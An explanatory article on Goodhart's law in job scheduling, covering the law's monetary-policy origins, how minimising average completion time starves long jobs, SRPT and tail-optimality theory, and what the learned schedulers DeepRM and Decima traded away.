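# Goodhart's law in learned resource allocation: what is lost when a system optimises average completion time

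## What is Goodhart's law, and why do schedulers have proxy objectives?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistic that tracks something people care about tends to stop tracking it once they use the statistic as a target. It comes from British monetary policy in the 1970s, and people now apply it to exams, hospital targets and computer programs that optimise a score. One such program is the scheduler, which decides which job runs next on a shared machine. Operators often tune schedulers to reduce average completion time, and researchers use machine learning to train them to do the same. Average completion time is then a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the machine's owners and users want.

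Suppose a university runs a cluster of 64 computers and its staff switch to a scheduler of this kind. The average time from submitting a job to finishing it falls from three hours to one, making this the best month on the staff's chart. But one user's simulation, which needs all 64 computers at once, has been in the queue for three weeks. The scheduler is working as designed. Whenever a few computers come free, it starts a small job that fits on them, so all 64 are never idle at the same time.

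### Where the law comes from

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he wrote the paper that gave the law its name, for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which had invited him, published the proceedings in 1976, and its bibliography names *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience* as the first paper to mention the law. The law is usually worded as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives this wording as the original. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart dropped the qualifier "tend to" and wrote that the regularity collapses when a government relies on it. He also called the law a "jocular footnote".

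The regularity he had in mind linked the quantity of money in the country to incomes and interest rates. Goodhart had helped to estimate it from past data and found it quite stable. The Bank used his work as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates alone could control money if the link held. After the policy changed in 1971, banks began to compete for deposits by offering much better rates, and broad money grew far faster than the equation predicted. The equation had broken down within a couple of years of being estimated. Critics blamed lax policy, while Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the change in how banks behaved. He also noticed that in most developced countries the worst breakdown almost always occurred in whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

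Most people now know the law in a shorter form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That sentence is from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, places it on page 308. Strathern was passing on an idea that Keith Hoskin had put in similar words a year earlier.

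The short form is catchier, but it also claims much more. Davies, in the essay *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure. Goodhart's problem was with a proxy, a quantity that had moved together with what the Bank wanted and then stopped doing so.

When a scheduler minimises average completion time, the average remains accurate, but a low average may no longer mean that users are well served. In a first-come, first-served queue, the average falls mostly when less work arrives or the owners buy more machines, and in both cases nearly everybody waits less. A manager reading years of logs from such a queue could reasonably conclude that a low average means contented users. A scheduler that is free to choose the order of jobs can also lower the average by choosing whose wait to shorten.

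### What a scheduler decides

A job is any unit of work that arrives, needs resources for some time and then finishes, such as a climate simulation, a file transfer or a request to a language model. At each moment, the scheduler decides which waiting jobs to start, on which machines, and sometimes whether to pause a running job.

Suppose a machine runs one job at a time, and three jobs arrive at noon. One needs eight hours and the other two need an hour each. The scheduler can start with the long job or leave it until last.

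| | Long job first | Short jobs first |
|---|---|---|
| Completion times (long, short, short) | 8, 9, 10 hours | 10, 1, 2 hours |
| Mean completion time | 9 hours | 4.33 hours |
| Slowdowns (long, short, short) | 1, 9, 10 | 1.25, 1, 2 |
| Slowest job | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Makespan | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Utilisation | 100% | 100% |

Completion time runs from a job's arrival to its finish, so it includes the wait. Slowdown is the completion time divided by the time the job would have taken with no waiting, so a one-hour job that finishes ten hours after it arrives has a slowdown of 10. Makespan is the time at which the last job of the batch finishes, and utilisation is the share of resources in use. Operators also watch the tail, meaning the slowest few per cent of jobs. With three jobs, the tail is the slowest one. On a real cluster, operators might track the 99th percentile, the completion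 time that 99 jobs in 100 do not exceed.

Running the short jobs first gives these three jobs the lowest possible mean completion time, and the result is hard to object to. The mean drops by half, and the long job finishes two hours later than it could have.

If a new one-hour job arrives every hour from two o'clock, the short jobs alone bring the load to 100 per cent. Load is the work arriving per unit of time as a share of what the system can do in that time. A scheduler that always picks the shortest job will run each new job as it arrives, and the long job will never run. This is called starvation, which means that a job waits without limit, or far longer than its size explains, because other jobs keep going ahead of it.

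On one machine, starvation this complete needs an unbroken stream of short jobs. It happens more easily in the 64-computer simulation, where a single busy computer is enough to block the large job, even when most of the cluster is empty. A scheduler can hold computers for a large job as they come free, but *Toward balanced and sustainable job scheduling for production supercomputers* (Tang, Ren and colleagues, 2013) describes how the reserved machines then stand idle while smaller jobs that could have used them wait.

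### Why designers choose the mean

Some of the reasons for using average completion time are practical. It is a single number, so two schedulers are easy to compare, and any system that logs when jobs arrive and finish already has the data to calculate it. It is also related to waiting, which is what users complain about.

Another reason comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step the program receives a description of the system, called the state, which includes the jobs in the queue, how long they have waited, and which machines are free. It then makes a decision, such as starting a particular job, and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns states into decisions, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. Schedulers are mostly trained in a simulator, which can replay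 months of jobs quickly and keeps early mistakes from affecting real users.

Mean completion time is easy to turn into a reward. The learner loses one point per hour for every job in the system, waiting or running. With the long job first, the example above has three jobs present for eight hours, two during the ninth and one during the tenth, so the learner loses 27 points. The completion times 8, 9 and 10 also add up to 27. With short jobs first, both totals are 13. The totals match because a job that spends ten hours in the system loses the learner exactly ten points. The learner can therefore get feedback every hour instead of waiting for jobs to finish.

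By the same arithmetic, if short jobs never stop coming, the policy with the best total reward never starts the long job, even though the reward includes a penalty for every hour that job waits. While the long job waits, two jobs are always present, the long one and the short one that is running, so the penalty is two points an hour. If the long job starts at two o'clock, short jobs pile up behind it for eight hours. The machine has no slack to clear the pile afterwards, so the penalty climbs to nine points an hour and stays there.

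### What the mean leaves out

Long waits for a few jobs barely change the average completion time. If one job in a thousand waits an extra hundred hours, the mean rises by six minutes. The average also doesn't measure fairness between users. Each job counts once whatever its size, so someone who submits a thousand small jobs has a thousand times the weight of someone who submits one large job. Tang and colleagues cite psychological experiments by Rafaeli and others in which fairness could matter more to people in queues than the length of the wait.

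Average completion time does not measure utilisation, which is mainly the owners' concern and is identical in the table above for means of 9 hours and 4.33 hours. It does not account for deadlines either, so a weather forecast that arrives ten minutes after the broadcast scores almost as well as one that arrives ten minutes before. It also leaves out energy use, although a system can often lower the mean slightly by keeping every machine at full power. Output quality is missing too, even though a language model's answer finishes sooner if it is shorter and a training run finishes sooner if it stops early.

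Operators know that they have many goals. Moab, a commercial scheduler for large clusters, supports more than 250 scheduling parameters, according to Tang and colleagues. Optimising only one number assumes that the measured part can stand for the whole. According to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, government targets for hospitals rest on the same assumption, that "what is omitted does not matter".

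### Three failures

When a scheduler with a good average serves people badly, there are three quite different explanations, and they call for different repairs.

The objective may omit a goal, as in the case of the starving eight-hour job. The reward measures exactly what its designer intended, but the optimal schedule is still bad for the person who submitted the job. *Notes on Targeting* (2023) describes a similar problem in hospitals, where a target that counts operations tends to lead a hospital to fill its theatres with short, simple procedures and put off long, complex ones. Measuring the same quantity better or using a better learner does not solve this problem.

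Even when the objective is sound, the score used to train or test the scheduler may not match it. A designer may want the lowest average over all jobs, while the program computes something slightly different. Tang and colleagues describe average waiting time, a standard measure, as an average over finished jobs, which leaves out a job that has waited three weeks and never started. If the one-hour jobs keep coming, the mean completion time in a log of finished jobs will settle towards about one hour, however long the eight-hour job has been waiting. A simulator that gets some detail of the real machines wrong can also make the score differ from the objective.

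People whose work is measured may also change their behaviour to suit the measure. England's hospitals had a four-hour target for emergency patients. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* recounts Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's finding that hospitals kept patients in ambulance queues until managers were sure of seeing them within four hours of admittance, and cancelled scheduled operations elsewhere during the measurement period. The patients waited just as long, but the recorded wait started later. Similarly, if a scheduler favours jobs with a short requested running time, a user has a reason to request less time than a job needs or to split a large job into many small ones. In Goodhart's own case, too, the banks changed their behaviour. A job can starve without anyone reacting to the measure, so starvation is further from the law's original setting and closer to Strathern's general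 version.

None of this makes every sacrifice a failure. Tang and colleagues replayed 9,300 real jobs from June 2010 in a simulator of Intrepid, a supercomputer with 40,960 nodes at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Their scheduler used hand-written rules, with no learning involved. It ranked jobs by a weighted sum:

priority = b × (score for time already waited) + (1 − b) × (score for a short requested running time)

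Both scores run from 0 to 100. Setting b to 1 gives first come, first served, and setting it to 0 gives shortest job first. A job counts as unfairly late if it starts later than it would have if nobody had submitted anything after it. With b at 1, the average wait was 245.2 minutes and 10 jobs were unfairly late. With b at one half, and with the scheduler placing jobs in groups of four instead of one at a time, the average wait fell to 70.4 minutes, but 49 jobs were unfairly late.

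The 49 late jobs are about half a per cent of the total, and many administrators would accept them to cut the average wait by more than two thirds. They might first want to know how late the jobs were, because a job that starts a minute late counts the same as one that starts a week late. But administrators who see both figures and accept the late jobs are making a trade-off. If a computing centre used the same setting and logged only the average wait, it would have the same 49 late jobs without knowing about them. If those jobs mattered, that would be a Goodhart failure, because starting jobs on time was a real goal and nobody was monitoring it.

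It is debatable who has to accept the loss. Users care about fast turnaround and fairness, as Tang and colleagues note, and owners care about utilisation, so an owner can knowingly accept a loss that falls entirely on other people. The test still works for easy cases. If the university's staff had decided to run jobs needing all 64 computers once a month, and had told their users, a three-week wait would have been part of the planned schedule. But they had made no such decision, and had only a chart of averages, which kept improving.

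## Why does the lowest average make long jobs wait?

The simulation in the university's queue was hard to place because it needed 64 computers at once. A long job can also be left waiting when it needs only one computer, and some simple arithmetic shows why.

### Swapping two neighbours

Suppose a batch of jobs is ready at noon, one machine runs them one at a time, and the scheduler knows how long each job takes. If a job that takes *a* hours runs just before a shorter one that takes *b* hours, swapping them makes the short job finish *a* hours earlier and the long job finish *b* hours later. No other job's completion time changes, because the pair still takes *a* + *b* hours in total. The sum of the completion times therefore falls by *a* − *b* hours.

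A swap like this lowers the average completion time of any order that has a longer job directly ahead of a shorter one. Only orders that run from shortest to longest have no such pair, so they have the lowest average. With the eight-hour job and two one-hour jobs from the previous section, moving the long job back one place cuts the sum of the completion times from 27 hours to 20, and moving it back again cuts it to 13.

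Long jobs wait because the average counts each job once, whatever its length. Moving a one-hour job ahead of an eight-hour job delays the long job by one hour but finishes the short one eight hours sooner, which lowers the average. If each job counted in proportion to its length, the gain and the loss from swapping jobs of lengths *a* and *b* would both be *a* × *b*, and the order would make no difference.

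### When jobs keep arriving

In most systems, jobs arrive over time instead of in one batch. If the scheduler can pause a job and resume it later without losing work, the rule that gives the lowest average is shortest remaining processing time (SRPT), which serves the job with the least work left. Linus Schrage published the proof in 1968. Harchol-Balter (2013), in *Scheduling*, explains that SRPT also beats a rule that ranks jobs by their original size, because it takes account of work already done. For example, under SRPT a ten-hour job with ten minutes left goes ahead of a new half-hour job.

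The swapping argument still works with slices of machine time in place of whole jobs. Suppose the machine is running one job while another has less left to do. Suppose instead that all the remaining machine time scheduled for these two jobs goes to the job with less left until it is done, and then to the other. The later of the two finishing times stays the same, because the pair needs as much machine time as before. The earlier one can only move earlier. No other job's finishing time changes, so the mean cannot rise.

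This proof assumes one machine, known job sizes and jobs that can be paused without overhead. It doesn't assume that arrivals are random or that the scheduler has information about future arrivals.

Little's law gives another way to see why SRPT works:

average number of jobs present = arrival rate × mean completion time

By Little's law, if 20 jobs arrive per hour and the mean completion time is half an hour, the system holds ten jobs on average. Scully's lecture slides, *What TCS Can Do for Queueing*, start from this law to explain why shortest remaining processing time (SRPT) scheduling is optimal. A scheduler cannot change how often jobs arrive, so it can lower the mean completion time only by reducing the average number of jobs present. The quickest way to reduce that number is to finish whichever job is closest to done.

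Job sizes are often unknown in advance, but long jobs can still be made to wait. Scully's slides give an example with one job that will take either 1 hour or 19 hours, with equal chances, and another known to take 9.9 hours. Although the uncertain job takes 10 hours on average, it is better to run it for an hour first, because it has an even chance of finishing in that time. If it doesn't finish, it has 18 hours left, so the scheduler moves it behind the other job. With this approach, the two completion times add up to 25.85 hours on average, against 29.8 hours if the known job goes first. The general rule, called the Gittins policy, gives the lowest average completion time on one machine when only the distribution of job sizes is known.

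A learned scheduler whose reward is a low mean is under the same pressure, even if nobody has told it about SRPT.

### One long job and a hundred short ones

Suppose a 10-hour job and a 1-hour job are waiting at hour 0. Another 1-hour job arrives each hour until there have been 100 1-hour jobs. The machine runs one job at a time and cannot interrupt a job that has started.

If the long job goes first, it takes 10 hours. Each short job then waits behind it or the resulting backlog and takes 11 hours, including the wait. The total is 10 + 100 × 11 = 1,110 hours, so the mean is 1,110/101, or about 11.0 hours.

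If short jobs go first, each one starts as it arrives and takes 1 hour. The long job starts at hour 100 and finishes 110 hours after it arrives. The total is 100 + 110 = 210 hours, and the mean is 210/101, or about 2.1 hours. The machine is busy for the same 110 hours in both cases.

There are compromises between these two schedules, but the mean never favours them. If the long job starts after *k* short jobs have run, the total is 1,110 − 9*k* hours. Each extra hour of delay costs the long job one hour and saves the next short job ten, so the total falls by nine every time, up to the last short job. (An average of squared completion times would rate the two extreme schedules as equal.)

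A longer stream of short jobs increases the contrast. With 1,000 short jobs, running the short jobs first gives a mean completion time of 2.0 hours, slightly lower than before, but the long job now takes 1,010 hours to finish.

### When long jobs don't lose

In that example, the short jobs take up all of the machine's time until they stop arriving. Suppose instead that a 1-hour job arrives every two hours, taking up half of the machine's time, and that the scheduler can interrupt a job. Under SRPT, each short job starts on arrival and finishes in 1 hour. The long job runs every other hour and finishes in 20 hours.

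People often treat processor sharing, which divides capacity equally among all jobs present, as the fair option. Here, one short job is always present alongside the long job, so each gets half the machine. Each short job takes 2 hours, and the long job takes 20 hours, as it does under SRPT. SRPT therefore halves the short jobs' completion times without delaying the long job.

This effect doesn't depend on the regular timetable. In *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling*, Bansal and Harchol-Balter (2001) compared the two rules in the M/G/1 queue, the standard model in this field. It has one server, jobs that arrive independently at random at a steady average rate, and job sizes drawn independently from a single distribution. SRPT also needs to know each job's size. People had avoided SRPT because they believed its gains came at the expense of large jobs, but Bansal and Harchol-Balter found the unfairness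 "surprisingly small".

If the load is at most one half, a job of any size does at least as well on average under SRPT as under processor sharing, whatever the distribution of job sizes.

To see where the half comes from, write ρ for the load and ρ(x) for the part of it that comes from jobs of size x or less. Processor sharing gives a job of size x a mean completion time of x/(1 − ρ). Under SRPT, the corresponding formula has two parts:

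λM(x) / [2(1 − ρ(x))²] + ∫₀ˣ dt / (1 − ρ(t))

Here λ is the arrival rate, and M(x) is the average squared job size when every job larger than x is counted as having size x. The first part is the wait before the job starts. The second is the time from its start to its finish, including interruptions by new jobs that are shorter than its remaining work.

The second part is smaller than x/(1 − ρ), because fewer and fewer newcomers can interrupt a job as it gets closer to finishing. A little calculus shows that the saving is at least λM(x)/(1 − ρ). SRPT is therefore at least as good for this job whenever the saving covers the initial wait, which it does if

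1 − ρ ≤ 2(1 − ρ(x))²

The inequality holds for any job with ρ(x) of at most one half. Since ρ(x) never exceeds the load ρ, it holds for every job when ρ is at most one half.

At higher loads, most jobs can still do at least as well under SRPT if job sizes are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large jobs are rare but account for much of the work. Suppose the largest 1 per cent of jobs make up half the work. For each of the other 99 per cent, ρ(x) is then at most half the total load. At any load below 100 per cent, ρ(x) is therefore less than one half, and these jobs all do at least as well under SRPT.

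The table below gives a job's expected slowdown, calculated from the formulas at a load of 90 per cent. One column uses exponential job sizes, which are light-tailed, meaning that very large jobs are extremely rare. Another uses Pareto sizes, for which the share of jobs larger than x falls off as x to the power −1.5.

| Job size | Processor sharing | SRPT, exponential sizes | SRPT, Pareto sizes |
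|---|---|---|---|
| The mean | 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 7 times the mean | 10 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 100 times the mean | 10 | practically no such jobs | 6.8 |

With exponential sizes, jobs more than about 4.3 times the mean, roughly one in 75, do worse under SRPT than under processor sharing. With these Pareto sizes, even a job 100 times the mean does better under SRPT. It has to wait for the small jobs, but they are only part of the load, and under processor sharing it would also have to share the machine with other very large jobs.

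Nearly everyone can gain because processor sharing can delay some jobs without finishing others any sooner. Two ten-hour jobs that share a machine both finish at hour 20, whereas running them one after the other finishes them at hours 10 and 20. *Nudge* (Grosof, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy built on this observation, the Fair Sojourn Protocol, which guarantees that no job finishes later than it would have under processor sharing. The guarantee holds for each job in every sequence of arrivals, not just on average, but the policy must know job sizes and the model has one server.

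Web servers were an obvious place to try SRPT because the size of a requested file is a good guide to how long the request will take. *The Case for SRPT Scheduling in Web Servers* (Harchol-Balter, Crovella and Park, 1998) listed the reasons systems rarely used SRPT, including unknown sizes, the overhead of interrupting jobs and the fear of starving large ones. In *Size-based Scheduling to Improve Web Performance*, Harchol-Balter, Schroeder and colleagues implemented SRPT in a server's operating-system kernel and asked whether reordering alone could reduce every request's expected response time. In theory, it can at moderate load, compared with processor sharing.

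When the load goes above 100 per cent, no rule can finish every job, and the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts. SRPT still finishes jobs up to the size at which the small jobs alone would fill the machine, and larger jobs starve. Processor sharing instead makes jobs of every size slow down more and more. SRPT clearly does better if the aim is to finish as many jobs as possible, but much worse if somebody bought the machine for the few large jobs.

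### Different rules hurt different jobs

SRPT is one way of favouring short jobs, and small changes to the rule matter. In *Classifying scheduling policies with respect to unfairness in an M/GI/1*, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2003) define three types of unfairness and find large classes of policies that fall into each. They again model one server with random arrivals.

At load ρ, processor sharing gives every job an expected slowdown of 1/(1 − ρ), and it is natural to call a rule unfair if jobs of some size have a higher expected slowdown than that. By this definition, SRPT is fair for every job-size distribution when the load is at most one half. At higher loads, whether it is fair depends on the distribution, as the table shows.

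First come, first served fails the test at every load if some jobs are small enough. A one-second job that arrives behind a long one waits as long as a large job would, and that wait is very long compared with the one-second job's size. The rule therefore treats short jobs very badly by the slowdown measure, although people tend to think it is fair because it respects the order of arrival.

Ranking jobs by original size, with interruptions allowed, also fails at every load, here by delaying the largest jobs. If job sizes have a maximum, smaller jobs can interrupt a job of that size until it finishes. These interruptions alone make its average completion time as long as under processor sharing. It must also wait for the smaller jobs that were there when it arrived, so its average completion time is always longer. Under SRPT, the same job would gain priority as it progressed, and near the end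 almost no other job could interrupt it. A designer who gives a scheduler each job's original size but not its remaining work removes this protection.

Fairness has several meanings. Wierman (2007), in *Scheduling for Today's Computer Systems*, separates proportional fairness, which compares slowdowns across job sizes, from predictability and from temporal fairness, which is about the order of arrival. This helps to reconcile Bansal and Harchol-Balter's reassuring result with the supercomputer simulation by Tang and colleagues, in which favouring short jobs made more jobs unfairly late. Bansal and Harchol-Balter looked at expected completion time for each job size, while Tang and colleagues used a temporal measure, counting jobs that later arrivals had delayed. A job can have a good expected completion time for its size and still be delayed by jobs that arrived after it.

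An expected completion time is also an average, this time over jobs of the same size. It says little about the unluckiest of them.

### The slowest jobs

Grosof and colleagues note that, for any finite sequence of jobs on one machine, first come, first served has the smallest possible maximum completion time. SRPT is the policy to use for the mean, but the best policy for the tail depends on the distribution of job sizes, so it is not always first come, first served.

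Theorists usually study the tail by asking how fast the chance of a completion time above t shrinks as t grows. A policy is *weakly tail-optimal* if, for very large t, this chance stays within some constant factor of what any other policy achieves. It is *strongly tail-optimal* if that factor is 1. The results in this part assume the M/G/1 queue.

With light-tailed sizes, the chance that a job takes longer than t to finish falls exponentially under first come, first served, roughly as C × e^(−γt), where C and γ are constants. Boxma and Zwart showed in 2007 that first come, first served is weakly optimal in this case, meaning that no policy can have a larger γ. SRPT has the smallest γ of any policy that keeps the machine busy. A job under first come, first served waits only for work that is already there when it arrives, whereas a long job under SRPT may have to wait until the machine runs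 out of shorter work, which new short jobs keep delaying.

With exponentially distributed job sizes and a load of 80 per cent, the chance that a job takes longer than a given time under first come, first served halves for every 3.5 mean job lengths added to that time. Under shortest remaining processing time (SRPT), halving the chance of a very long completion time takes about 62 extra mean job lengths.

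With heavy-tailed sizes the ranking reverses. Under first come, first served, one enormous job holds up everything behind it, so many ordinary jobs have enormous completion times. With the Pareto sizes from the table, doubling t divides the chance of exceeding it by only about 1.4. Under SRPT, doubling t divides the chance by about 2.8, and SRPT is strongly optimal. Its tail has a simple form for large t:

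chance that completion time exceeds t ≈ chance that job size exceeds (1 − ρ)t

At 80 per cent load, then, the tail of jobs that take more than 100 hours consists essentially of large jobs, those with more than 20 hours of work. Making long jobs wait is good for the tail here, because the alternative is to make the other jobs wait for them.

Grosof and colleagues report a result by Wierman and Zwart that a single policy can be good in both cases only if it uses some information about the system, such as its load. A variant of processor sharing that uses the load is good in both cases, at least in the weak sense.

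It isn't obvious which case applies to a real cluster. Computing workloads often look heavy-tailed, but Grosof and colleagues point out that many systems limit how long a job may run, and any such limit makes the distribution mathematically light-tailed. *On the stochastic and asymptotic improvement of First-Come First-Served and Nudge scheduling* (Van Houdt, 2022) also counts truncated heavy tails as light. So if a computing centre introduces a one-week limit that no job has ever reached, the better policy under the theorems changes from SRPT to first come, first served. The theorems are about the limit of ever longer waits, so this change may matter only for waits longer than any in the centre's logs. An operator who cares about the 99th percentile has to measure or simulate it.

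### A limited number of swaps

When job sizes are light-tailed, favouring short jobs does not always damage the far end of the tail. Grosof and colleagues showed this with a policy called Nudge, disproving a long-held suspicion that first come, first served was strongly optimal. Nudge serves jobs in order of arrival, except that when a small job arrives directly behind a large one, the two swap places, and neither can swap again.

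This is the swap that opened this section. Repeated without limit, it leads to shortest first and the long job's 110 hours. If each job is swapped at most once and the cut-offs for "small" and "large" are suitable, then for every time t it lowers the chance that a job takes longer than t, so the mean and all the percentiles improve. In simulations of several common distributions at 80 per cent load, the improvement over first come, first served was 4 to 7 per cent throughout the tail. The improvement is in the distribution over many jobs, and a large job that gives up its place still finishes later.

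Van Houdt let a small job pass up to K large ones. The best K is usually neither 1 nor unlimited, according to Yu and Scully (2024), in *Strongly Tail-Optimal Scheduling in the Light-Tailed M/G/1*. They went on to find a strongly optimal policy, called γ-Boost. It serves jobs in order of arrival but pretends that each one arrived earlier than it did, by an amount called its boost:

boost(s) = (1/γ) × log(1 / (1 − e^(−γs)))

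Here s is the job's size, which the scheduler must know, and γ is the decay rate from above. Smaller jobs get larger boosts. If the mean size is one hour, sizes are exponentially distributed and the load is 80 per cent, then γ is 0.2 per hour. A one-hour job gets a boost of about 8.5 hours, and a ten-hour job gets about 0.7 hours. A one-hour job can overtake a ten-hour job only if it arrives no more than about 7.8 hours after it.

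With these boosts applied to the 101 jobs, eight short jobs go ahead of the long one, which starts at hour 8 and finishes at hour 18 instead of hour 110. The mean completion time rises from 2.1 hours to 10.3. This example is harsher than Yu and Scully's model because the short jobs leave the machine no spare time to catch up. Still, it shows how much a low mean can depend on making one job wait indefinitely.

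### More than one machine

Almost all of this theory is about a single server, but most clusters have many. The case for holding back long jobs is weaker with many servers, because a long job on one leaves the others free for short jobs.

Suppose two machines have two 1-hour jobs and one 2-hour job. Starting with both short jobs gives completion times of 1, 1 and 3 hours, and one machine sits idle for the last two hours. Starting the long job alongside a short one gives 1, 2 and 2. The mean is the same, but both machines are free by hour 2 for whatever arrives next. *SPLIT* (Li, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf, 2026) cites a proof by Grosof and Hurtado-Lange that a policy which gives large jobs some priority has a slightly lower mean than SRPT at every load. So on several machines, strict SRPT isn't the best policy even for the mean, though it comes close as the load approaches 100 per cent.

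Li and colleagues mainly studied the tail. They assumed heavy-tailed sizes, random arrivals, *n* identical servers and jobs that can pause without losing work. They proved that with several servers, SRPT is still weakly tail-optimal but no longer strongly so. Their policy, SPLIT, runs SRPT on all but one of the servers and reserves the last for the largest job in the system. If job sizes are known and the load is below (n − 1)/n, SPLIT is strongly tail-optimal. At such loads the other servers can keep up with everything else, so reserving one server delays the short jobs only a little.

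At higher loads, reserving a whole server for a huge job makes the other servers fall behind for as long as that job runs. Ten servers at 92 per cent load, for example, have only 0.8 of a server's capacity to spare. Li, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf (2026), in *DynaSPLIT*, a manuscript submitted to a journal, vary the large job's share instead. Their policy gives the largest job almost all of the spare capacity and holds back a small margin for the others, and the margin shrinks as the job gets larger. The policy is strongly tail-optimal in the limit. In simulations of ten billion jobs, its tail was still somewhat above the theoretical best at the longest completion times that could be estimated reliably, but was approaching it.

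## What have learned schedulers given up to lower the average?

The designers of the policies in the previous section decided in advance which jobs should go first. A learned scheduler instead starts with more or less random decisions and keeps whatever raises its reward, so nobody knows what it has given up until they inspect its decisions or measure something other than the reward. The papers on two early systems, DeepRM and Decima, report enough of both to show what each system gave up.

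### DeepRM

*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) presented DeepRM, a small neural network that learned to schedule jobs on a simulated cluster with a single pool of processors and memory. Jobs arrived at random. The scheduler was given each job's running time and resource needs, and could not pause a job once it had started. Four jobs in five lasted one to three time steps and the rest lasted 10 to 15, so the long jobs made up about 61 per cent of the work.

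DeepRM had a different reward for each objective:

- For mean completion time, the reward at each step was minus the number of unfinished jobs.
- For mean slowdown, it was minus the sum of 1/duration over the unfinished jobs.

The first reward is the one from the opening section, counted in time steps instead of hours. The second reward deducts a total of *C*/*T* points for a job that needs *T* steps and spends *C* steps in the system, and this ratio is the job's slowdown.

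Mao and colleagues chose slowdown, a job's completion time divided by its duration, as their main objective because large jobs can dominate the mean completion time. Dividing by duration stops a long job from adding a large number to the score just by running, but it also gives less weight to each step the job spends waiting. Keeping a 12-step job waiting for ten steps adds 10/12 of a point, less than the full point added when a one-step job waits for a single step.

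The policy trained to minimise slowdown often held jobs back even when the cluster had room for them. At a load of 110 per cent, it did this in 23.4 per cent of time steps. More than 99 per cent of the jobs it held back lasted at least ten steps.

Shortest remaining processing time (SRPT) never leaves a machine idle like this, because it can start a long job and pause it when a short one arrives. DeepRM could not pause jobs, so starting a long one committed resources for at least ten steps. Suppose one machine is free, a 12-step job is waiting and a one-step job will arrive one step from now. If the long job starts at once, both jobs take 12 steps from arrival to finish. If the machine waits a step and runs the short job first, the short job takes one step and the long job takes 14. Waiting reduces the mean completion time from 12 steps to 7.5, and the mean slowdown from 6.5 to about 1.1.

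DeepRM had no information about future arrivals, but it learned from simulated ones to leave room for short jobs that might arrive. Mao and colleagues compared it with Tetris*, a hand-written rule that balances a preference for short jobs against tight packing and always starts a job if one fits. DeepRM greatly reduced the slowdown of short jobs but increased that of long jobs. The average slowdown fell because there were four short jobs for every long one.

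Mao and colleagues call this the optimal strategy under heavy load, and it may well be optimal for average slowdown. But at 110 per cent load, more work arrives than the cluster can do, so unused capacity adds to a backlog that is already growing. They also describe a reward for utilisation but report no test of it, so it is hard to say how much useful work is lost in the idle steps.

DeepRM's design limited the damage, because the policy could choose only among the ten jobs that had waited longest and received only a count of the rest. Holding back ten long jobs at once would have filled all ten places and blocked every short job behind them, so the policy could not gain by delaying long jobs indefinitely.

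### Two averages, two policies

Slowdown and completion time are calculated from the same list of finishing times, and a scheduler can lower either by favouring short jobs, so a policy that is good at one might reasonably be expected to be good at the other. Mao and colleagues tested this at a load of 130 per cent by scoring each trained policy on both measures, alongside Tetris*, shortest job first and a rule based only on packing jobs tightly.

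| Policy | Mean slowdown | Mean completion time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, slowdown reward | 2.81 | 17.55 |
| DeepRM, completion-time reward | 4.16 | 15.08 |
| Tetris* | 4.59 | 16.25 |
| Shortest job first | 4.89 | 16.59 |
| Packing only | 12.46 | 27.98 |

Each DeepRM policy performed best on the measure it was trained to optimise. On completion time, the slowdown policy was 16 per cent worse than the completion-time policy and also worse than shortest job first, which involves no learning. This is probably because the slowdown reward penalises delays to long jobs only lightly. Delaying a 12-step job by ten steps adds little to the slowdown penalty, but it adds ten steps to the sum of completion times.

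The completion-time policy had a mean slowdown 48 per cent above the slowdown policy's, but it still beat all three hand-written rules on that measure. Optimising one measure therefore doesn't always make a related one worse than it was before. Replacing Tetris* with the completion-time policy would have improved both averages, while replacing it with the slowdown policy would have made completion times worse.

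These results come from a toy cluster with invented jobs, and each experiment lasted only 50 time steps. They show clearly what the rewards encourage, but the sizes of the effects would not carry over to a real cluster.

### Decima

Three years later, *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) tested a more realistic system, Decima, on real computers. Decima scheduled jobs for Spark, a program that splits data processing across many machines. A Spark job has stages, some of which need the results of others, and worker processes called executors carry them out. Decima decided which stage to run next and how many executors that stage's job could use.

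Decima made decisions at irregular moments, such as when a job arrived or a stage finished, so its reward had to allow for the time between them. After decision *k* it was

rₖ = −(tₖ − tₖ₋₁) × Jₖ

where tₖ − tₖ₋₁ is the time since the previous decision and Jₖ is the number of jobs in the system during that time. Every job present gets older by tₖ − tₖ₋₁, so the penalties add up to the sum of the completion times, as they do under DeepRM's completion-time reward. Training reduced the penalty per unit of time, which is the average number of jobs present, and by Little's law that reduces the mean completion time.

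The test cluster had 25 worker machines with two executors each. The jobs were queries from TPC-H, a standard database benchmark, and 23 per cent of them contained 82 per cent of the work. When 20 jobs arrived as a batch, Decima's mean completion time was 21 per cent lower than the best hand-written rule's. When 1,000 jobs arrived one at a time, at a load of about 85 per cent, it was 29 per cent lower than with the only hand-written rule that could keep up. In the busiest hours, Decima finished jobs about twice as fast.

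The gain came from finishing small jobs sooner, mainly by giving them more executors. Strict shortest-first scheduling went too far by giving every available executor to the smallest job, because a query speeds up only to a point. One of the benchmark queries gained nothing beyond 20 parallel tasks, even with 100 gigabytes to read. The extra executors wasted effort, and the backlog grew. When Mao and colleagues removed such overheads from their simulator, shortest-first again did better than the tuned rule, as the single-machine theory would suggest. Decima mostly gave small jobs extra executors only while these still helped, so total work stayed about the same as under the tuned rule.

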